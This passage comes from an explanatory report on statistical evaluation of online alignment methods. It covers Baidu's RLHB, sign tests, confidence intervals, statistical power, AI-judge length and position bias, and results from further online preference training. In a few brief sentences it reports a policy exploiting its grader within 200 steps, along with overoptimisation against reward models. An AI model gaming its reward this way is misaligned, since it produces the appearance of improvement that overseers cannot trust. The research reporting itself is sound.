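But gaps in GPT-4's knowledge explain only part of the disagreement. A judge that often guesses will produce results closer to an even split, which could explain why GPT-4's judgements didn't show that RLHF+RLHB was better than RLHF. Guessing can't easily explain why GPT-4 preferred RLHF to SFT 71% of the time. To produce that result, GPT-4 must have responded to a consistent difference between the two models' answers, either a real improvement that Baidu's scales didn't capture or a feature that GPT-4 overvalues.

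Answer length is one possible explanation for the disagreement between GPT-4 and the graders. AI judges often favour longer answers, whereas redundant or overly long answers get lower scores on Baidu's scales. If RLHF made the answers longer, GPT-4 could have seen a large improvement where the graders saw none. The paper doesn't report average answer lengths, which would have made this easy to check.

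The human grades are also uncertain. The 80% consistency figure applies to the comparisons used to train the reward model, and the paper gives no equivalent for the quality and satisfaction grades. It also doesn't state whether the graders knew which model had written each answer. The team justified using search logs by arguing that annotators' preferences differ from those of real users, but then used annotators to judge the outcome. If those preferences do differ, a high grade from Baidu's staff doesn't show that users would like the new answers better.

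### What the experiment leaves out

The paper reports that the difference between 19% wins and 6% losses was significant in a sign test, but it doesn't give p-values, confidence intervals or the number of test queries. The strength of that evidence depends on how many queries there were.

The experiment also has no control in which the RLHF model trains for longer on its old data, so some of the 7-point gain could have come from extra training alone. Another useful control would have been to fine-tune the RLHF model directly on the logged answers that users liked, which would have shown whether the adversarial procedure was worth its instability.

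Part of RLHB's gain over RLHF might come from the wording of its prompts, a problem most other methods don't have. RLHB models are designed to receive an instruction with each query asking for the most favourable user behaviour, while an ordinary RLHF model gets no such instruction. Giving the RLHF model the same instruction would have taken almost no effort and would have separated the effect of the prompt from the effect of the training.

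Finally, Jiang and colleagues report no live A/B test. They list verification "on the online platform" among their contributions, but their results come only from GPT-4 and the human graders. Baidu could have shown the RLHF and RLHF+RLHB models to randomly chosen users and counted their likes, dislikes and changed queries. This would have been the most direct test of a method that learns from those same users.

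### What Baidu did next

Jiang and colleagues submitted the paper on 1 May 2024, and its public record lists no later version and no journal or conference. Two of the four researchers, Lingyong Yan and Dawei Yin, returned to the method a year later in *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which describes a complete AI search system at Baidu, with separate components that plan a search, carry it out and write the answer. It includes RLHB as the way to train the writing component on user feedback and repeats the method's equations, but gives no new result for it.

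Baidu ran the system in a live A/B test on 1% of its search traffic. Users changed their queries 1.45% less often, viewed 1.04% more pages and spent 0.52% more time on them, and daily active users rose by 1.85%. All four differences were significant at the 0.05 level. Professional annotators, who didn't know which system had produced each result, also favoured the new system on complex queries, where its win rate was 13 points higher than its loss rate. But the comparison was with Baidu's older web search, so these gains can't be attributed to RLHB alone. The paper suggests that Baidu still considered RLHB worth describing in 2025, which is some evidence that it had confidence in the method, but not of how large the effect was.

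A different Baidu project provides better evidence about learning from clicks. In *From Prompting to Alignment*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025), again including Yin, trained a model to suggest follow-up queries to users of Baidu's AI assistant. They first applied DPO to raw clicks, treating clicked suggestions as preferred and the others as rejected. They then trained a separate model on 14 days of logs to predict click rates, and used its predictions to choose the preferred and rejected suggestions over several rounds of DPO. A 7-day A/B test compared the resulting system with the original SFT model. The table shows the change in click rate relative to SFT.

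| Task | DPO on raw clicks, estimated | Iterative DPO on predicted click rates, estimated | Full system in the live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three suggested follow-up queries | −0.5% | +120% | +63% |
| Phrases for refining a writing request | +0.8% | +56% | +24% |
| One hint in the search box | +7% | +78% | +42% |

Raw clicks were too noisy to help much on the first two tasks. Predicted click rates worked far better, although the live gains were only about half what the predictor estimated. Min and colleagues explain that the predictor was trained on the SFT model's suggestions and was less reliable on new ones that attracted unusually many clicks. It also tended to favour longer queries and near-duplicates, so they had to match the lengths of the preferred and rejected suggestions and filter out the repetition.

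RLHBC also used a model of user behaviour as its reward, and Baidu's result suggests that RLHBC's failure may not apply to the approach in general. Min and colleagues say an effective click predictor needs millions to billions of examples, whereas RLHBC's classifier had about 100,000. Clicks also measure success much more directly for a suggested query, which exists to be clicked, than for an answer, which may satisfy the user without a click.

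*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, a 2026 paper on AI search at RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, reports the kind of live test that the 2024 paper lacked. Researchers randomly assigned users to a newly trained answer model or the one already in production. Users of the new model spent time reading the answers more often, and they skipped answers and repeated their searches less often. But the baseline was an SFT model, as in the query-suggestion test, so the result doesn't show what the training would have added to a model already trained with RLHF.

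## How do you tell a win-loss result from chance?

The sign test, which Baidu's team used, checks whether a new model's lead could be luck by dividing the lead by the square root of the number of comparisons that weren't ties. If the model wins 19 comparisons, loses 6 and ties the rest, it leads by 13, and the square root of 25 is 5, so the ratio is 2.6. Two equally good models would produce a ratio above 1.96 or below -1.96 only about 5% of the time. The test assumes that each prompt provides independent evidence and that the judge doesn't favour one model for irrelevant reasons, and both assumptions often fail.

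### The sign test

If two models are equally good, each decisive comparison is like the toss of a fair coin. Over many tosses, heads minus tails averages zero, and its standard deviation is the square root of the number of tosses. With W wins and L losses, the test statistic is therefore

z = (W − L) / √(W + L)

If there are n prompts, a win share of w and a loss share of l, this becomes

z = √n · (w − l) / √(w + l)

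If the win and loss shares stay the same, doubling z takes four times as many prompts. A z above 1.96 or below -1.96 corresponds to a two-sided p-value below 0.05. The square of z is the statistic in McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same items.

The normal curve behind the 1.96 is only an approximation, and with few decisive comparisons it is better to count coin tosses exactly. If D comparisons are decisive and the leading model wins W of them, the exact two-sided p-value is

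p = 2 · [C(D, W) + C(D, W + 1) + … + C(D, D)] / 2^D

where C(D, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from D. For 19 wins and 6 losses, the approximation gives p = 0.009 and the exact formula gives 0.015.

A p-value doesn't show how large the lead is. For that, score each prompt +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The average score is the net preference, w − l. Its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample of prompts to another, is

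SE = √[(w + l − (w − l)²) / n]

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the net preference. With 19 wins, 6 losses and 75 ties, it is about 3.5 to 22.5 percentage points. The sign test leaves out the (w − l)² term because it assumes that the true net preference is zero.

Intervals of this kind are too narrow in small samples. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals for a model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, its interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistics software includes, or a Bayesian calculation. For 19 wins in 25 decisive comparisons, the Wilson interval for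 the share of wins is about 57% to 89%.

The Bayesian version also gives the probability that the new model is better, which a p-value doesn't. If every win share is equally plausible beforehand, that probability is 99.5% for 19 wins and 6 losses, and about 87% for 22 wins and 15 losses.

### What ties do to a win rate

The sign test ignores ties because they don't favour either model. But leaving them out of the reported result makes the gain look much bigger. Baidu's 19% wins, 75% ties and 6% losses can be reported as a win rate of 19%, as 56.5% if each tie counts as half a win, or as 76% of decisive comparisons. All three are correct and give the same z for a given number of prompts. Readers need the tie rate to see that most users would notice no difference in quality grade.

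A win rate reported without its tie rate usually can't be tested. A model that wins 40% of comparisons has a net preference of +25 points if 45% are ties and 15% are losses, but −20 points if the other 60% are all losses. A win rate above 50% can still be tested by assuming the worst case, that every other comparison was a loss. In GPT-4's comparisons, Baidu's RLHF model beat the SFT model 71% of the time. Even if the rest were all losses, by the formula, about 22 prompts would be enough to make that result significant.

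Ties become more common as models improve. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, recommends statistical methods that account for ties, since good models may differ on very few examples.

### How many prompts did Baidu use?

Jiang and colleagues don't report how many prompts they tested, but their significance results constrain the number. A split of 19% wins to 6% losses reaches the 5% level with about 57 prompts. (The exact test needs a few more. With 68 prompts, 13 wins and 4 losses would match the published percentages and give p = 0.049.)

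The classifier-based model won 22% of comparisons and lost 15%, a gap that needs about 290 prompts to be significant. The paper describes the result as only near significance. If that means a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, and if all the human comparisons used the same prompts, there were roughly 204 to 290 prompts. This range is an inference, not a reported figure. Because the paper rounds its percentages, the unrounded gap could be from 6 to 8 points, which alone widens the range to about 155 to 395 prompts.

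With 250 prompts, near the middle of the range, the results would be as follows.

| Model compared with RLHF | Net preference | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF+RLHB | 13 points | 7 to 19 | 4.1 |
| RLHF+RLHBC | 7 points | −0.5 to 14.5 | 1.8 |

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the RLHF+RLHB result. The standard error would have to more than double before the result lost significance. But the interval is wide, and a company might make a different decision about adopting the method if the gain were 7 points rather than 19.

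The evidence that RLHB is better than RLHBC is much weaker. Their net preferences differ by 6 points, with an interval of about −4 to 16 if we treat the two comparisons as independent. The correct interval may be narrower, because the comparisons share a baseline and probably the prompts. Comparing the two models directly would have been more informative.

The 7-point rise in good and excellent answers, from about 53% to 60%, is also uncertain. If the two models had answered different sets of 250 prompts, the interval would be about −2 to 16 points. But they probably answered the same ones, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why this helps. Some prompts are hard for both models, and comparing the models prompt by prompt removes that shared variation. The standard error of the difference is

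SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval shrinks to about 1 to 13 points, so whether the gain is significant depends on a correlation that the paper doesn't report. Anyone with the individual grades could calculate it in minutes.

### How many prompts does a test need?

A test can also miss a real improvement. Its power is the probability that it finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. To reach this, the expected z has to be about 2.8, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus a margin of 0.84 for bad luck. Solving the sign test formula for n gives

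n ≈ 7.84 · (w + l) / (w − l)²

The number of prompts you need grows with the inverse square of the net preference you want to detect, so detecting a net preference half as large takes four times as many prompts.

| True net preference | 25% of comparisons decisive | 50% decisive | All decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 | 390 | 780 |
| 5 points | 780 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 9,800 | 19,600 |

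For the same net preference, a result with more ties takes fewer prompts to tell from chance, because fewer wins and losses cancel out. At a net preference of 5 points, a model that wins 15% and loses 10% is easier to distinguish from its predecessor than one that wins 52.5% and loses 47.5%.

These numbers are far higher than is common. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons based on human ratings, from 41 papers at a 2019 language processing conference. In 69% of the comparisons, people rated 100 items or fewer. The most common design used 100 items and three raters. In simulations with typical variation between raters, this design had too little power to detect differences smaller than a fifth of the rating scale.

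Later alignment research has used even fewer. *Progressively Label Enhancement for Large Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Xu and Geng, 2024) compared its training method with several others on 50 randomly chosen queries, with five human annotators and Anthropic's Claude as judges. If none of the 50 comparisons is a tie, a model needs 33 wins (66%) for significance. If half are ties, it needs 18 of the remaining 25. Without ties, a model would need a true win rate of around 70% to have about an 80% chance of reaching significance. The test set contained about 8,550 examples, so Claude could have judged responses to many more queries even if human ratings were too expensive.

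Small tests also exaggerate the gains they detect. Suppose the true net preference is 5 points, half the comparisons are decisive, and there are 250 prompts. The test will detect the improvement only about 20% of the time. Because the measured lead has to reach 8.8 points to be significant, every significant result in the right direction overstates the true gain by at least three quarters. If researchers publish only these results, a modest improvement will look large to readers.

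Low statistical power could also explain why the Baidu team's human comparisons showed no clear difference between RLHF and SFT. With 250 prompts and 30% of comparisons decisive, a test would miss a true 5-point gain about 70% of the time.

A developer who can't find more prompts can sample several answers to each and average the scores, which reduces the effect of chance differences between answers. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, scoring two answers per question cuts the variance by a third and scoring four cuts it by half. Even unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds, because the choice of questions still adds variance. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature so that the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, because this changes the behaviour being measured and can even increase the variance.

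### Why the usual interval is too narrow

These formulas all assume that each prompt adds independent information and that the developer tested one model chosen in advance. Evaluations often break these assumptions, which usually makes a result look more certain than it is.

#### Several ratings of the same prompt

If five people each judge the same 50 prompts, they produce 250 judgments, but another judgment of the same two answers adds less information than a judgment of a new pair. If judgments of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 250 judgments carry about as much information as 83 independent ones, and using n = 250 makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.7. The simplest correction is to average the scores for each prompt and use the number of prompts as n.

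#### Related prompts

The same problem arises when prompts come in groups, such as several turns from one conversation, many queries from one user, or translations of the same question. Here the correction is a clustered standard error. With s for each prompt's score of +1, 0 or −1 and s̄ for the average score, the calculation adds up s − s̄ within each group, squares each group's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n:

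SE = (1/n) · √[Σ over groups (Σ within group (s − s̄))²]

If related prompts tend to have the same result, their deviations add up before being squared, which makes the clustered standard error larger than the usual one. Miller calculated both for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and the clustered standard error was about three times as large. On another reading benchmark it was only 10% larger, so the size of the difference is hard to guess without calculating it.

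Clustered confidence intervals are still unreliable in small samples, because the formula needs a fair number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they were too narrow on small benchmarks, and only intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every benchmark size.

#### Disagreement between raters

People often disagree about which answer is better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers and about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

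Random disagreement between raters makes a real gain look smaller. Suppose one answer in every pair is better, raters must choose one, and each rater independently makes the wrong choice at the same rate. If two raters agree on a fraction *a* of pairs, the measured net preference shrinks to √(2*a* − 1) of its true value, and the test needs 1/(2*a* − 1) times as many prompts. At 72.6% agreement, a true net preference of 10 points would appear as 6.7, and detecting it would take about 2.2 times as many prompts. Taking the majority vote of three such raters would raise the measured figure to about 8.6.

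Consistent differences in taste are harder to deal with. If three raters all dislike bullet points, testing another thousand prompts will measure their dislike more precisely but won't show whether other people share it. Card and colleagues recommend using more raters per item and a mixed-effects model, which is a regression that estimates how much scores vary between raters and between items, and accounts for both when calculating the uncertainty of the result. The model is reliable only with a reasonable number of raters. A company with a fixed budget can also divide its prompts among many raters, giving enough of the prompts to more than one rater to measure how much they agree.

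#### Variation between training runs

An interval based on prompts applies only to the two models compared. If the company trained the new model again with the data in a different order, it might get a better or worse one. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference data, changing only the order, and found that the models disagreed considerably about the strength of preference in some pairs. Policies trained against different reward models could therefore learn somewhat different habits, although Wang and colleagues didn't measure how much this would change the win rate.

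A company deciding whether to release a finished model can ignore variation between training runs, because it will release only that model. To show that a *method* works, researchers should repeat the training and treat each run as one observation. Suppose five runs have net preferences of 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12 points. The average is 7 and the standard error is 1.7. With only five runs, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average instead of 1.96, so it runs from about 2 to 12 points. With two runs, it would extend 12.7 standard errors on either side and be almost useless.

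Jiang and colleagues report one model for each method. Their sign test therefore supports the claim that this RLHF+RLHB model beat this RLHF model, but it doesn't measure how reliably RLHB would produce such an improvement. This is a serious gap because they found the adversarial training sensitive to its settings.

#### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and usually keep the one that scores best. Part of its score will be luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all as good as the old model, each is tested against it on a separate set of 250 prompts, and half the comparisons are ties. On average, the top scorer will appear to lead the old model by about 8 points. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint makes their scores rise and fall together, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

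The cleanest correction is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and test only that checkpoint on another. If there are too few prompts for two sets, the developer can divide the significance threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With 20 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025 and the required z rises from 1.96 to about 3.0.

The same correction applies to comparisons between many models. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, reanalyses a public leaderboard of several models. After correction for multiple comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. Baidu's 19:6 result would remain significant after correction for 20 tests, since its p-value at 250 prompts is about 0.00004, far below the threshold. The near-significant result for RLHF+RLHBC would have little support.

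### When the judge is an AI model

An AI judge's random errors average out over thousands of comparisons, but its biases don't. A slight but consistent preference for something irrelevant can therefore produce a highly statistically significant win for a model that people don't prefer.

Position bias, the effect of answer order on the verdict, is easier to handle than length bias. Randomising the order turns the bias into noise. Judging each pair in both orders, as Baidu's team did, also shows how often the order changed the verdict. Liu and colleagues counted a win only if Claude preferred the same answer both times, and treated a split verdict as a tie. Because both verdicts concern the same prompt, counting them as two observations would make the standard error too small by a factor of up to 1.4.

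A judge that favors longer answers will favor them in either position, so swapping the order does not correct for length bias. A length-controlled win rate does, using a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the difference in length and other factors. It estimates how often the new model would win if the answers were equally long. This can overcorrect if the extra length contains information that users want. A useful check is to have people compare a sample of pairs in which the new model's answer is the same length as the old model's or shorter.

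A more general approach is to measure the judge's errors against human decisions and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from medical testing, where doctors face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. They apply it to judgments of whether an answer is correct, but it works for win rates too. For pairs without ties, let q₁ be the probability that the judge picks the new model when people prefer it, and q₀ the probability that it picks the old model when people prefer that one. Then

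true win rate = (measured win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose people prefer each model's answer on half the prompts. The judge agrees with them on 80% of the pairs where they prefer the new model but only 70% where they prefer the old one, perhaps because the new answers are longer. It therefore wrongly picks the new model on 30% of the latter pairs, and the measured win rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. With 1,000 prompts, z is 3.2 and the p-value is about 0.002, even though the new model is no better. The formula gives the true win rate, (0.55 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) = 50%.

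The corrected figure is much less certain than the original because the developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the error rates in the example were estimated from 200 human-labelled pairs, evenly split between the models, the interval would grow from about ±3 points to ±13. More AI judgments would barely narrow it. If those 200 pairs were a random sample of the test prompts, the human labels alone would give an interval of about ±7 points, so using the AI judge would make the estimate less precise. If the judge were right 90% of the time whichever model humans preferred, enough AI judgments could narrow the corrected interval to about ±5 points. The correction is worth making mainly when the judge is good.

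The correction also depends on using the right error rates. Measuring them once and reusing them for later models would save a lot of labelling, and Lee and colleagues show that this works if the judge's mistakes depend only on which answer is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) finds that this condition can fail badly when the answers come from different models. Fiedler had AI judges mark two models' answers to exam questions and measured their accuracy as q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect marking. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. In the worst case he found, using one model's error rates to correct both models' results produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

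Online alignment is likely to cause this kind of problem because it is meant to change the model's answers. Error rates measured on the old RLHF model's answers may not apply to the new model, especially if training has taught it something the judge overvalues, so the developer needs new human labels for the pairs being compared. Fiedler got more stable results from a method called PPI++, which starts with the result of human verdicts on a small sample and adjusts it according to how the AI judge's verdicts on the full test set differ from its verdicts on that sample. In his simulations with a true difference of 5 points, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time, even when the judge was much more accurate on one model's answers than on the other's.

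## How much do further online rounds add in controlled experiments?

When researchers take a released chat model and train it further online, AI judges usually score the new version much higher. Its win rate on AlpacaEval has risen by 20 to 57 points. Later rounds add much less than the first, and it is often unclear how much of the gain comes from fresh feedback. In one experiment, online training beat offline training on the same prompts by 30 points. In another, its lead was less than 2 points, well within sampling error.

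### Early comparisons

Two early studies found that online feedback helps, but they compared alternative ways of training a model and did not measure a finished RLHF model before and after a further step. One is Anthropic's 2022 comparison, described earlier, of two 52-billion-parameter policies trained on equal amounts of data. Bai and colleagues published the crowdworkers' preference only as a chart of Elo scores.

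In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2024) used an AI model, PaLM 2-L, in place of human annotators. During training, a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, generated two answers to each prompt, and PaLM 2-L chose the better one. DPO then updated the smaller model before it generated the next answers. The offline version started from the same SFT model but trained on human labels collected beforehand.

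On a summarisation task, human raters preferred the online version to the offline one about 66% of the time, averaged over DPO and two similar methods. For DPO alone, the online version won 63.7% of comparisons, tied 28.6% and lost 7.7%. These percentages fit 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses on 91 prompts, which would give a net preference of 56 points, plus or minus 13. In a four-way comparison of online DPO, offline DPO and two forms of reinforcement learning, raters chose online DPO's summary 58% of the time and called 26% of the comparisons ties, while no other method won more than 7%.

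Much of this advantage depended on the annotator. With PaLM 2-L choosing the preferred answers, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of comparisons judged by Gemini Pro, another Google model. With an annotator the same size as the policy, online DPO won only 36%. Human raters also gave that version a slightly lower average score than offline DPO, 3.41 against 3.46 out of 5.

### Adding online training to a released chat model

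Lanchantin and colleagues came closer to the practical question because they started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already aligned with human preferences. They trained it on 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. A fixed reward model scored several answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair for DPO.

The gain of about 56 points on AlpacaEval depends heavily on the judge, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo. When GPT-4o judged the same benchmark, the win rate rose from 32.0% to 62.8%, a gain of about 31 points. The advantage over offline DPO also fell, from 30 points to 23. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, online training gained 39 points over the starting model with the first judge and 23 with the second. (One of the paper's tables appears to have two column headings swapped. These figures follow the order that agrees with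 its other results.)

Sampling error on the AlpacaEval gains is only 3 or 4 points, so chance can't explain either gain. But users might not notice an improvement of that size. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model scored 19 points higher on AlpacaEval than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from the same family almost nine times its size. Yet it solved only 35% of the problems on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, while the larger model solved 67%. A model evidently doesn't have to be more capable to score higher on AlpacaEval, and part of the gain may come from style.

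Training on answers from a slightly outdated copy of the model worked about as well as using the latest version. A semi-online version that refreshed the answering model every 10 updates won 81.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, against 83.1% for the fully online version, a difference within sampling error. In separate runs on maths problems, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. In preference training, however, waiting 100 updates made training too unstable, probably because it went through the whole set of prompts about three times between refreshes. Refreshing less often lets a company generate answers in large parallel batches, which is cheaper.

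In one run, Lanchantin and colleagues took a model that had just been trained online on ChatGPT users' prompts and added a second online stage on maths problems with checkable answers. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 62.8% to 71.9%, and its MATH500 accuracy from 35.0% to 54.7%. A second stage can therefore help, but this one used right-or-wrong rewards instead of preferences, and 100,000 problems where the first stage had only 1,000 prompts, so we can't tell from this run what more of the same feedback would have done.

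### Learning from what users write back

Many users who are unhappy with an answer explain what they wanted. Jin, Xu and colleagues studied a million ChatGPT conversations in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) and found that about 27% of user messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share was 83%. They used these messages to train the same Llama model in two ways.

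In the first method, the model rewrites its earlier answer in light of the user's complaint, and DPO trains on the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. The second method also works for requests that got no follow-up. A language model summarises each user's past conversations as a "persona", a short description of what that user tends to like. The policy then writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them given the persona, and online DPO trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

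In the human study, ten people each judged 50 randomly chosen turns without knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred the first method's answers to those of the original Llama model in 72.6% of comparisons, and the second method's in 74.0%. The margin of error would be about 4 points if all 500 judgments were independent, but it is wider because each person made 50 of them. If people's true preference rates varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, the margin would be about 8 points, and both methods would still clearly beat the original model.

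So the further training worked, at least for these ten people. Jin and colleagues' two control arms are well suited to testing whether the users' feedback was responsible. In one control, the model rewrote its answers without seeing the complaint. In the other, the reward model scored the same prompts without the persona. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, compared every model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones in held-out conversations from 100 users.

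| Method | Win rate in users' conversations | Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Generic reward | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward based on the user's persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

In users' conversations, the rewriting method gained 19.5 points, while the control gained 13.8 without any user feedback. The feedback added about 6 points, and the persona about 3. On AlpacaEval, which has no individual users, each added less than 1 point. Most of the benefit came from further preference training on realistic prompts, which a company could run without collecting user feedback.

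Users' messages also needed heavy filtering. Without quality filters, Jin and colleagues' rewriting method gained only 2.5 points on the user-based test and 3.3 on the standard benchmarks, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 with them. The filters used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original answer, so the final result depends on that model's scores as well as the users' feedback. Training on feedback from 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount from 10.

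The users had been talking to ChatGPT, and the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama before training, so this wasn't a live feedback loop. A user's complaint about missing detail might therefore follow an answer that the user never saw. Jin and colleagues expect a continually updated model to gain much more, but they didn't test one. Such a gain might take a lot of feedback. In Google's experiment, Guo and colleagues needed about 256,000 samples to change their model's behaviour visibly, which they considered far too many for one user to supply.

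Comparing AlpacaEval scores across papers calls for caution. Jin and colleagues measured 20.9% for the original Llama model, while Lanchantin and colleagues measured 27.3%, both with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. This 6-point difference between research set-ups is larger than many of the gains in this field.

### Fresh written feedback from an expert

Some feedback is too expensive to collect for every answer. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether a small number of detailed written reviews could keep a cheaper grader accurate as the policy changed. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model, standing in for the human expert, reviewed a sample of the answers. They trained each policy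 against a grader based on that policy's original model.

Anthropic's assistants go through preference training before release, so Haiku 4.5 is a reasonable example of an already aligned model. It is less clear how well Qwen3-8B fits that description.

Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 graded answers. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. They treated these gains as the most that training could achieve and measured how much of them other methods recovered with fewer graded answers.

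| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Training against an unchanged grader | 8%, or 3 points | 39%, or 7 points |
| Improving the task prompt, with no training | No gain | 25%, or 4.5 points |
| Giving the grader an updated rubric each round | Up to 35%, or 14 points | About 35%, or 6 points |
| Fine-tuning the grader on fresh reviews | 80–100%, or 31–39 points | 100%, or 18 points |

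After three rounds of updating the rubric with expert feedback, Haiku 4.5 did no better than it had against the original grader, provided that training stopped before overoptimisation set in. Adding examples of the expert's reviews to the grader's prompt didn't help either. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may need less guidance about how to grade.

Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's reviews was far more effective. In the lighter of the two Haiku set-ups, the grader learned from 3,000 initial reviews and another 1,500 after every 250 training steps. The policy recovered the full 18 points with about a tenth of the reviews that direct training used. The reviews had to contain the expert's reasoning. When the researchers trained the Qwen grader only on numerical scores, each update brought it back into agreement with the expert, but the policy began to exploit it within 200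 steps.

These results support using fresh feedback, but the comparison with an unchanged grader combines two changes. Fine-tuning taught the grader how the expert judges, and repeating it kept the grader accurate on new answers. The expert, a Claude model, also judged the final results, so a policy that had learned its tastes would look better than it might to a human specialist. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice and report noticeable variation between runs. The difference between recovering 35% and 39% of Haiku's possible gain is less than 1 point and probably means nothing, but random variation is unlikely to explain an 11-point lead.

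### Do the gains shrink from round to round?

Further online rounds usually improve the model. The clearest figures come from Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*. They derived feedback from existing web text instead of users' reactions. A language model turned each text into a question that the text could answer. The policy then answered the question several times, and a reward model scored its answers using the original text as a reference.

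The starting model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Tan and colleagues label it "SFT" in their tables but also mention an undisclosed RLHF process, so it may not count as an RLHF baseline. They split 60,000 prompts into three equal sets and trained on one set per round, using new answers from the latest model. For the offline control, they trained once on all 60,000 prompts, using the starting model's answers. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

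| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Gain over previous round | Raw win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.11% | | 14.72% | 1,676 |
| After round 1 | 30.85% | 13.74 points | 28.62% | 1,821 |
| After round 2 | 34.07% | 3.22 points | 35.48% | 2,200 |
| After round 3 | 37.51% | 3.44 points | 42.31% | 2,587 |
| One offline pass | 35.93% | | 33.05% | 1,705 |

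In this experiment, the first round produced two thirds of the total gain with a third of the prompts. The second and third rounds each added much less, in about equal amounts. If the scores are treated as independent, each of these later gains is too small to distinguish from chance. Together they come to 6.7 points, with a margin of error of about 4.6, so the model probably did keep improving.

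But refreshing the answers may not have caused that improvement, because each round also added 20,000 new training prompts. The offline control had all the same training prompts and finished only 1.58 points behind. With 805 test prompts, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the two scores were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +6 points. Both models answered the same test prompts, which narrows the interval, but their results would need a correlation of almost 0.9 for the difference to be statistically significant.

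The final model's answers were also 52% longer than the offline model's. The final model led by 9.3 points on raw win rate, but most of that lead disappeared after the correction for length, so the raw figure greatly overstates the gain from the extra rounds.

Ye and Benton saw a similar pattern with rubrics, where performance hardly improved after the first update in either setting. Correcting a grader's judgment through its prompt also became harder once the policy had trained against that grader. In the simulated four-round experiment described earlier, most methods likewise improved little after the third round.

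One likely reason is that good answers are harder to rank. In the Anthropic study, the final preference model matched crowdworkers' choices in 74% of comparisons between the original models' answers, 70% between answers selected as the best of several, and 67% between answers from the online rounds. Bai and colleagues still expected online data to help. To keep the answers varied, they collected labels on several versions of the policy at once.

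Gains don't always shrink from one round to the next. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports gains of 12.7, 3.0 and 8.5 points over three iterations of training Zephyr, an open chat model, on other models' answers. A small gain in the second round therefore doesn't prove that a third would be useless.

### The main results side by side

Gains in the table are differences in win rate unless stated otherwise. The AlpacaEval margins are for 95% intervals and assume independent scores. They are based on published standard errors where available and on estimates from 805 prompts otherwise.

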